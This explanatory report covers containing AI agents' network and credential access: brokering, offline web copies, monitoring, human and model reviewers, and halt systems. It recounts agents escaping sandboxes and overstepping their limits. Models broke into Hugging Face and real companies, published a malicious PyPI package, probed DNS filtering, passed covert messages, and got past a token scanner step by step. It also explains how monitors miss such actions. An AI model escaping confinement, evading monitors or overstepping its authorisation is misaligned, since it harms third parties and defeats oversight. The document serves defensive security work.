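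With credential brokering, the February phishing exercise could have failed, because Claude would have had no cloud credentials to send. But brokering only works if the deployer also removes the other copies of those credentials. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose passwords and tokens in configuration files, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

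The larger limitation is that a broker stops an attacker from stealing a key but not from using it through the agent. The proxy adds the wiki token to any permitted request for the wiki, whether the request serves the user or an attacker, so it is itself a deputy of the kind Hardy described. If the key permits deleting a project, an agent can delete the project without ever seeing the key. Anthropic tells deployers whose agents have permissive credentials for an allowed domain to make sure the agent can't use that domain to leak data or trigger further network requests. This is sound advice, but following it means filling in the table above for every domain, which takes much less work when the credential is narrower.

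### Narrower credentials

A deployer can narrow a credential by time, by operation and by holder.

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the desktop's key store and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login. Someone who steals the token gets fewer rights, and for a shorter time, than someone who steals the user's password. The short lifetime protects less against misuse by the agent, because the agent has the token for as long as it needs it.

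Limiting which operations an agent can perform helps reduce misuse. Anthropic says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. A deployer can enforce read-only access in the proxy, by allowing only methods such as GET, or at the service, by issuing a credential that can't change anything. The credential is usually better because it applies whichever route a request takes, and because the service's own code determines which operations change data, whereas a proxy has to infer this from the method or the request body.

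Read-only access does not prevent leaks. An agent can put data in the address of a GET request, which sends it to whoever runs the service. Some reads also cause actions elsewhere. For example, if a package server doesn't have the package an agent requests, it may fetch it from the public registry.

Giving each workload its own credentials limits how far one failure spreads. Suppose one agent files tickets for one project and another agent reads the code of a different project. If they share a key, the key must allow both, so each agent gets the other's access. The deployer then can't tell from the service's log which agent did what, and can't cut off one without stopping the other. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for an internal package service until July 2026, when OpenAI removed it from new workloads after a security incident.

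It is less clear whether an agent should have its own identity. An agent that inherits its user's permissions can do everything the user can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. An agent with its own identity avoids this, but an administrator has to decide what every new agent may do. Anthropic considers the question open and suspects the answer is a blend of the two approaches.

### Services with their own internet access

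All these remedies apply to requests the agent makes. They don't apply to the connections that a permitted service makes afterwards.

Package servers are the standard example of a system with internet access acting for one without it. Many deployers keep sandboxes away from the public registries and run an internal server that downloads packages and hands out copies. OpenAI's ChatGPT seems to have a similar arrangement. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) reported experiments in which the sandbox blocked ordinary web requests from the user's code but let package managers install software through internal proxies. ChatGPT also had a privileged tool that could download from selected public addresses, which code in the sandbox could not do itself.

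To find out what an agent can reach in the worst case, a deployer can start with the services it may call, add everything those services may call, and repeat until the list stops growing. Suppose the sandbox's allowlist has one entry, a package server, and the package server may connect to anything. After two steps the list contains the whole internet. If a firewall restricts the package server to two public registries, the list is much shorter, but the registries are services too, so the deployer also has to check what they will do on request. This is a modern form of Lampson's second rule, that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves trusted or confined.

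According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability reached the internet in July 2026 through a flaw in a permitted package service, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI intended the service to use its internet access only to download packages, but the flaw let the models use the connection for other things.

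The package server also accepted files, and agents that were supposed to be working separately used it to leave each other messages. A deployer who thinks of a package server only as a place to download from would probably not have looked for that.

This weakness also exists outside AI laboratories. GitLab (2026), whose product hosts and builds code, notes that any workload that runs code behind an egress list has the same structure, including hosted sandboxes and the machines companies use to test software automatically.

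### OpenAI's network after the incident

OpenAI had already repaired the package service once, after an outage in early July. It removed exposed credentials, blocked a route agents had used to gain higher privileges, and rebuilt the service. Within days, the models found new flaws. Repairing individual flaws is necessary, but it is a poor main defence against models that can find previously unknown ones.

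The redesign therefore starts from the assumption that some component will fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the aim that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and to reduce standing privileges, which are rights an account has even when it isn't using them.

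OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, describes the network controls in more detail. Technical controls block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system ("transitive" access). The one exception is a service that supplies cached web content. Two separate layers restrict each workload, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain reachable.

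Before, an agent that took over the package service would have gained the service's own route to the internet. Under this design, the service should have little or no route outward. The rules that restrict it are in a component the service can't alter, so the agent would need a second flaw, in different software, to get around them.

How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two layers can fail together. If each had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail about once in 10,000 cases. If one bug or one administrator account could defeat both, they would fail together closer to once in 100. These numbers are only illustrative, and an agent that searches for flaws is not much like a random failure. But the difference between them shows why OpenAI insists on independent controls. Two firewalls that run the same software from the same settings file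 may provide only one layer of protection.

The stated aim may be too modest, because it concerns a single compromise, and the models in July chained together flaws in several systems. OpenAI's answer is to overlap several controls and add detection, so that a chain must be longer to succeed and more of its steps trigger alarms. That approach seems right, but OpenAI has not published measurements of how long a chain the new network can withstand.

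OpenAI paused the affected research runs immediately after the incident, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its most capable upcoming model at the time, were still waiting. An ordinary company could do some of this security work with far less effort by putting a firewall around its package server, making the server read-only for agents, and giving each workload its own credential.

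OpenAI went further in October, when it said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company built offline environments to replace the internet and had its strongest models attack the strengthened boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings.

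## Replacing the live internet with copies

A model can practise searching the web without a connection to it. In the offline environments that OpenAI announced in October 2026, the model's search and browsing tools work on a large collection of web pages that the company saved and indexed in advance. Copies can also replace package servers, or the sites where an agent would post a message or place an order. The agent reads, clicks and installs much as it would online, but nothing it sends reaches a real company or person. The only stricter control is to remove the network altogether. An environment made entirely of copies is one of the few practical ways to follow Lampson's second rule, because everything the agent can call is confined too.

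### What a copy keeps and what it loses

| Copy | What the agent can still do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Saved web pages with a search index | Search, follow links, read and compare | Pages nobody saved, and anything that changed afterwards |
| Package mirror | Install software and the packages it depends on | New releases, including security fixes |
| Simulated service | Place orders, post, open tickets and see the site respond | Real stock, real money and real people who answer |

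An agent searching saved pages still needs most of the skills of searching the live web, such as choosing queries and deciding which results to open. Using a local index also prevents its queries from leaking to a search company.

Simulated services take more work because they have to respond to what the agent does. APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) points to WebArena, an independent research project that recreates a shop, a forum, a content management system and a site for software projects, all of which researchers can run on their own machines. WebArena scores an agent partly by what has changed on the site. If the task was to create a software project, for instance, it checks that a project meeting the requirements now exists. A copy can be better than the original for this kind of scoring because the evaluator can inspect its database and reset it before the next run.

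A copy isolates the agent only if it is self-contained. A package mirror or web cache that fetches missing items from the original source is still a live connection, so an offline server has to return an error instead. Freezing a mirror at a fixed date can also keep out later versions that give away answers, which were a problem for the *Avalon-M1* team.

Full replacement suits training and testing better than everyday use. A model practising search can learn as much from last month's news as from today's, but a deployed coding agent has to submit its changes to the real project, and a booking assistant has to book a real class. A company could still give its coding agent saved documentation and a frozen package mirror, and leave one monitored channel open for submitting its changes.

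### The September pause

OpenAI was already using a stored copy of the web for some training in September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a search task on 20 September in which all internet traffic should have gone to that copy. The agent found a gap in the DNS filtering and reached a public chatbot. The task, according to APPSO, was to identify a person from biographical details and clues from a blog, and nobody had asked the agent to test the network. The agent sent the clues to the chatbot but still failed to identify the person.

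The filter around the copy failed, but the copy's contents probably mattered too, because the agent began looking for other routes after its search tool found nothing. A persistent agent has more reason to test the filter when the copy lacks the answer, so gaps in a copy are a security concern as well as a nuisance.

OpenAI had written a safety case for its training, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours despite the detection.

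OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further attacks of its own on the system. The pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success).

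Under the measures OpenAI published in November, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start with the order, so the total delay also depends on how quickly monitoring detects the access.

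### Layers around the offline world

The October policy extended offline interaction to all of OpenAI's frontier training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company based the policy on the current state of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring and internet security. The policy will stay in place until better safeguards exist.

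APPSO describes the security layers on OpenAI's Linux machines. The agent's code runs in a container, which limits the files and processes it can touch. The container runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code that breaks out of the container doesn't yet control the physical server. Firewalls outside the server restrict its connections, and account permissions restrict which cloud services it can use. These outer limits are for cases where a model has taken over the server itself. Monitoring checks for unauthorised activity, and researchers can pause a run and step in.

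A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't just unplug the network cable. OpenAI says the system still needs some outside connections to collect performance metrics, keep logs and manage logins. The agent's environment is offline, but the machines that run it keep these connections, which the outer layer has to protect.

OpenAI tested that layer separately. It built a replica of the system and gave agents full control of the server, along with source code, configuration files and documentation on vulnerabilities. OpenAI assumed for this test that the sandbox and the monitoring had already failed. This is a good way to find out whether two layers are independent, because an outer layer that testers attack only from inside a working sandbox may never face a serious attack. In one test, the agent got requests out to external addresses. The weak component was a metrics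 service that the firewall had to let the server reach. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems it found.

The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Some of the flaws were in software that many other companies use, and according to Constantin, OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to open-source isolation projects such as gVisor and Kata Containers. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) notes that agents in supposedly isolated tasks could also signal to each other through shared hardware, although most of these channels were slow and researchers had usually supplied hints.

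OpenAI reported that its agents found no easy way to get out without its monitors noticing. It also expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about, so a clean result today is weak evidence about next year's models, and the tests need to be repeated with each new one. All this is expensive. Even before the September incident, OpenAI wrote that raising its security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

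Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Constantin reports. That summer, it had found that several tests it believed to be offline had been online all along.

### Tests that reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a piece of secret information. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several laboratories, had built the environments. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August:

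- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
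- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident from Irregular's tests. Its model exploited a real website that shared a name with a fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. The model needed only a basic security weakness to break in, and it didn't have to escape from anything.

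Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website in July, read information there and changed the database, according to QbitAI's *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express (September 2026).

Irregular's misconfiguration affected more than one laboratory because the laboratories used the same supplier. The matching names were a separate, easily avoided mistake. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as .test, so that no real site can use them. But a target called bank.test is obviously fake, and evaluators often want their scenarios to look real.

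### Why a statement in the prompt is no barrier

Telling a model "You do not have internet access" does not disconnect it from the network. In these tests, the statement may also have done harm by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's first account relied heavily on this explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models acted on false information.

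In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that partly withdrew this diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

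The other two models Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target because the exercise network could reach it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually stopped, but in most of the restarted runs it carried on attacking, so stopping may have been luck.

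A more accurate prompt might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but probably less with Mythos 5. Anthropic now asks evaluators to list what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If the environment is misconfigured, such a claim is false just when the model most needs accurate information, but an instruction still applies. Neither change to the prompt blocks the connection, though, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

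Newer models behave better, but the barrier is still necessary. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Checking the isolation

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and neither it nor Irregular had noticed that the configuration was wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

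By default, the sandbox has no internet access except a connection to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The Cowork leak went through that API, so this connection also needs a rule about accounts. The evaluator must verify the configuration before every evaluation.

The simplest check is a program inside the sandbox that tries to connect to the outside and reports an error if it succeeds, much like the probes Davidovich and colleagues used. A single web request would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment, but it might well have missed the gap in OpenAI's DNS filter. The probes therefore need to cover every route on the deployer's list, including name lookups and package servers.

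Fixed probes find only the gaps that somebody thought to test for. Anthropic therefore also wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. Evaluators tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. People supervise the attempt closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out on each run, ten trial attempts would reveal the problem only about 1% of the time. An evaluation of 2,000 runs, however, would have about an 86% chance of at least one escape.

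Evaluators should also confirm that the task has a solution. If a target is offline or a challenge is broken, agents often look for another way to finish. This happened in at least two of the Claude incidents, where the model looked on the internet after it had trouble reaching the fictional target. The September incident at OpenAI was similar, in that the search tool didn't contain the answer.

During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs. It had to modify the classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Each run in the Irregular tests involved roughly 10 to 34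 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene.

The network traffic may be the most reliable of the three things to watch. Anthropic tested new monitors that review the model's written reasoning after the fact, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A firewall log would have shown a connection to a public address whatever the model had written.

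Evaluators can also search old records, but this is slow and easy to get wrong. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have got online. That review missed a group of runs that also turned out to have had internet access, including the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces such as public addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, but by then one was more than half a year old. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything themselves.

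### The case for live access

Some evaluators deliberately connect their tests to the internet. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did so in a July 2026 exercise so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. If an agent fails a sealed test because it lacks a program that a real attacker could download in a minute, its score understates what it can do. Laboratories use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a low score could lead them to release it with too few.

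This is a serious argument, but an evaluator can supply much of what is missing. Common hacking tools, manuals and lists of known vulnerabilities can go on a mirror inside the sandbox. The evaluator can log every request the mirror couldn't answer, add whatever seems relevant and run the test again. Some gap will remain, because an agent online might find something useful that nobody thought to copy, or need a service that responds in ways a simulation doesn't. For most tests the gap is probably small enough to accept, and evaluators can report the score as a lower bound.

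Live access also creates risks for people who never agreed to take part. In the institute's test, an OpenAI model took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside services, neither of which was necessary for the task. Anthropic's August guidelines still allow exceptions when an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet. In those cases, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This condition is sensible but hard to meet. OpenAI detected its September breach within 15 minutes but couldn't halt the run for hours.

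Copies are better for testing what a model can do than how it tends to behave. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is also a simulation, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result, and a live test that could settle the question might hurt someone.

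Offline training may make models more likely to mistake real systems for simulations. Anthropic's research model mistook the live internet for a replica, and a model trained in an environment of saved pages and simulated shops will have better reason to make the same guess. Developers may have to train models to treat any system as real unless they have clear evidence that it isn't.

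## Watching the traffic that is allowed through

An agent doing real work has to send data to outside services, so the deployer has to watch the routes that stay open. A permitted route becomes a monitored channel when the deployer has a complete record of its traffic, a check that considers both content and context, a person or program that acts on the check's results, and a way to stop the agent.

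If one of these is missing, the others may achieve little. In OpenAI's September breach, the monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown failed. In the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI did not seem to know that its agents had built a message board and were working together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called watching agent logs closely "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the highest-risk workloads.

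### What to record

A proxy's log of destinations, methods and paths often contains too little information to identify a leak. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions make an agent send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. The evidence is in what the agent read before the call and what its user had asked for, so the log has to include both. Anthropic also prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay.

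The check needs context too. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the automatic reviewer in Claude Code now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another reviewer the company tried, which read only the agent's tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested because it couldn't see the requests.

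The agent must not be able to edit the log. By default, Anthropic's reviewer blocks attempts to disable logging. Storing the log outside the sandbox is safer because it doesn't rely on the reviewer to detect tampering.

### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors staff computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic recalls that when their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that isolates Claude also blocks the software from monitoring activity inside it, so all of Cowork's work looks like one opaque process from outside.

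So far, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. It advises others who build such products to plan early for conversations about this.

A customer could in principle also install detection software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took over the machine could switch it off. Recording requests and tool calls at the boundary, as they leave the machine, avoids that problem. These records show only what crosses the boundary, which is enough to detect most leaks but not to work out how an attack began. Anthropic later moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. The connectors are now easier to monitor but less isolated, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

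### Before the action or after it

A monitor can prevent an action only by checking it beforehand. Checking afterwards can only limit the damage, but it lets the monitor take longer, use a larger model and see how the action turned out, without interrupting harmless work. Whether that is good enough depends mostly on whether the deployer can undo the action.

| What the agent did | What the deployer can do afterwards | What may remain |
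|---|---|---|
| Changed a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Usually nothing |
| Leaked a password | Revoke it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Leaked private data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup, if there is one | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Published something | Withdraw it | Copies, and work that builds on them |
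| Sent someone a message | Send a correction | Whatever the person did because of it |

Claude Code's automatic mode follows roughly this logic. It allows edits inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve data exfiltration. A user who wants to send the data has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

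Publication is hard to reverse even when the deployer reacts quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, got past the restrictions on external access, and posted its method publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The disclosure did little harm, but a leaked customer database would have been just as hard to recall.

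### People who approve almost everything

The simplest check before an action is to ask the user. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, shell command and network connection, but within weeks Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of prompts in the company's earlier figures and 97% by August 2026.

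Approval rates alone don't measure how many dangerous requests people would catch. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

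The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own systems, but that doesn't explain why they got worse as they saw more prompts.

Anthropic cut prompts by 84% with sandboxing, which would reduce 100 prompts to 16. If the experiment is a guide, a user who sees 16 prompts would still catch only roughly one dangerous command in six, which is better than one in 20 but still poor.

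The subject of an approval prompt also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give the user something to judge, and they come up less often. A deployer who needs human approval should probably save it for plans and the few irreversible actions.

Many users choose to remove permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, and almost all of those allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

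### A model as the reviewer

In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model takes over most of these decisions. It reviews actions such as shell commands, web requests and connector calls before they run. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and tends towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It removes the tool results because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in them.

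Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on two sets of real actions. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the reviewer accepted that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

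BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of this weakness. The test used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches or cancelling a task. The scenarios varied in how clearly the user had specified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Automatic mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. This result doesn't contradict the 17% from ordinary use, because the scenarios deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It does suggest that any reviewer would have a poor basis for a decision when the request is vague.

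Part of the 81% miss rate arises because Claude Code lets some kinds of action through without review. Based on the published counts, about 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer. Among the 160 actions that did, the miss rate was 70.3%. This check, too, fails Anderson's condition that it must always be invoked.

Even so, the reviewer did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 that it allowed, so adding a tired human behind it would have helped little. Anthropic makes the product and designed the comparison, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the design alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

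### One alarm in six

The share of alarms that are real depends on both the reviewer's error rates and how common harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer catches about 8 and misses 2. It also stops 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40. About one in six of the 48 alarms is therefore real.

The rate of one harmful action in 1,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

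| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | About 2 in 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | About 1 in 50 |

As a model improves, its harmful actions get rarer, as in the lower rows of the table. A larger share of the alarms is then false, so the people who handle them have more reason to stop taking them seriously, just as approval fatigue leads people to stop scrutinizing the actions they approve.

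The second stage is there to reduce false alarms. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, which would produce about 850 false alarms in the example, and only about one alarm in 90 would be real. But the second stage also allows some actions that the first had correctly blocked, so the miss rate rises from 6.6% to 17%. Every further filter between an alarm and a person can discard real alarms in the same way. If there are four filters and each keeps 95% of the real alarms it receives, only about 81% reach a person. A company that reports only how often its first monitor raises a flag therefore leaves out how often a person would look.

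A deployer can tolerate far fewer false alarms if each one wakes three teams at night than if it only makes the agent retry. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a blocked action goes back to Claude with the reason, and Claude usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user, or ends the session if there is no user.

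The number of blocks is also weak evidence that a monitor works. Gusto, a payroll company, found a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself produce a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions.

### Escalation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more workloads. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

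Monitors run less often the more resources they need. Small classifiers run all the time, inspecting the model's internal activity at every token it produces. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls this layer 0. The layers above it are a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates further, a fuller automated investigation, and people. The investigators check tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

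OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is a sensible default when the teams don't yet know what is happening.

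Together, the two deadlines allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test was online for about that long, which was long enough for real systems to install it. Detection on this schedule can cut short a long intrusion, but it would come too late to prevent many irreversible harms. Late detection was also a problem in the UK AI Security Institute's July test.

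OpenAI's monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. A spokesperson said customers will not pay for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

Most deployers can't copy the bottom layer, because they rent their models and have no access to the models' internal activity. They can still run a reviewer over tool calls and proxy logs.

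The one public figure for how many alarms such a system produces comes from OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, which a small team can read. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level of alert, which could mean that nothing so serious happened or that the monitor missed it. The system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI hopes that faster reviews will eventually let it check actions before they happen.

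### Halting a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the company's 35-second halt, which keeps track of all its research jobs that use a model.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room halts a job. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. Whenever a job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions instead of looking them up each time. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

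If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Claude Code, by default, runs commands unprotected if its sandbox can't start. Refusing is safer, but it means a fault in one system can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep Control Room reliable, and its engineers may have a reason to want a way around it.

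A halt of this kind cuts the agent off from its model. It doesn't recall a request that has already gone out, and a program the agent started earlier may keep running. A deployer who wants to stop everything must also end the sandbox's processes, close its network route and revoke its credentials.

### Steps that matter only in sequence

Suppose the coding agent comments on a public project. On Monday it mentions the name of one of the company's servers. On Wednesday, in a different ticket, it gives the version of the software on that server, and on Friday it notes that the upgrade will have to wait a month. A reviewer that reads each comment separately would approve all three because each is ordinary on its own, but an attacker who reads them together could learn which machine to attack, how, and for how long.

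OpenAI saw the same pattern in an agent's actions. Its long-running model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to a problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the system that scored the task. A scanner for login tokens blocked the first attempt. The model then got past the scanner using steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session. If the model seems to be trying to bypass a safeguard, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue if it was a false alarm.

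The model had been open about its purpose, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A monitor that read those comments could easily have caught it, but Anthropic's reviewer deliberately ignores what the agent writes. An agent that hid its purpose could mislead a monitor that relies on its words, but would have less success against one that looks only at actions. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, and a deployer who is able to run both should do so.

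Following a sequence of steps also requires a record that links them. Shared credentials leave gaps in that record, as do separate logs for tickets and web requests. Delegation causes a similar gap. When Claude passes part of a job to a second agent, that agent's reviewer sees Claude's instruction in place of the user's request, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when Claude hands it over, and reviews the second agent's whole history before its results come back.

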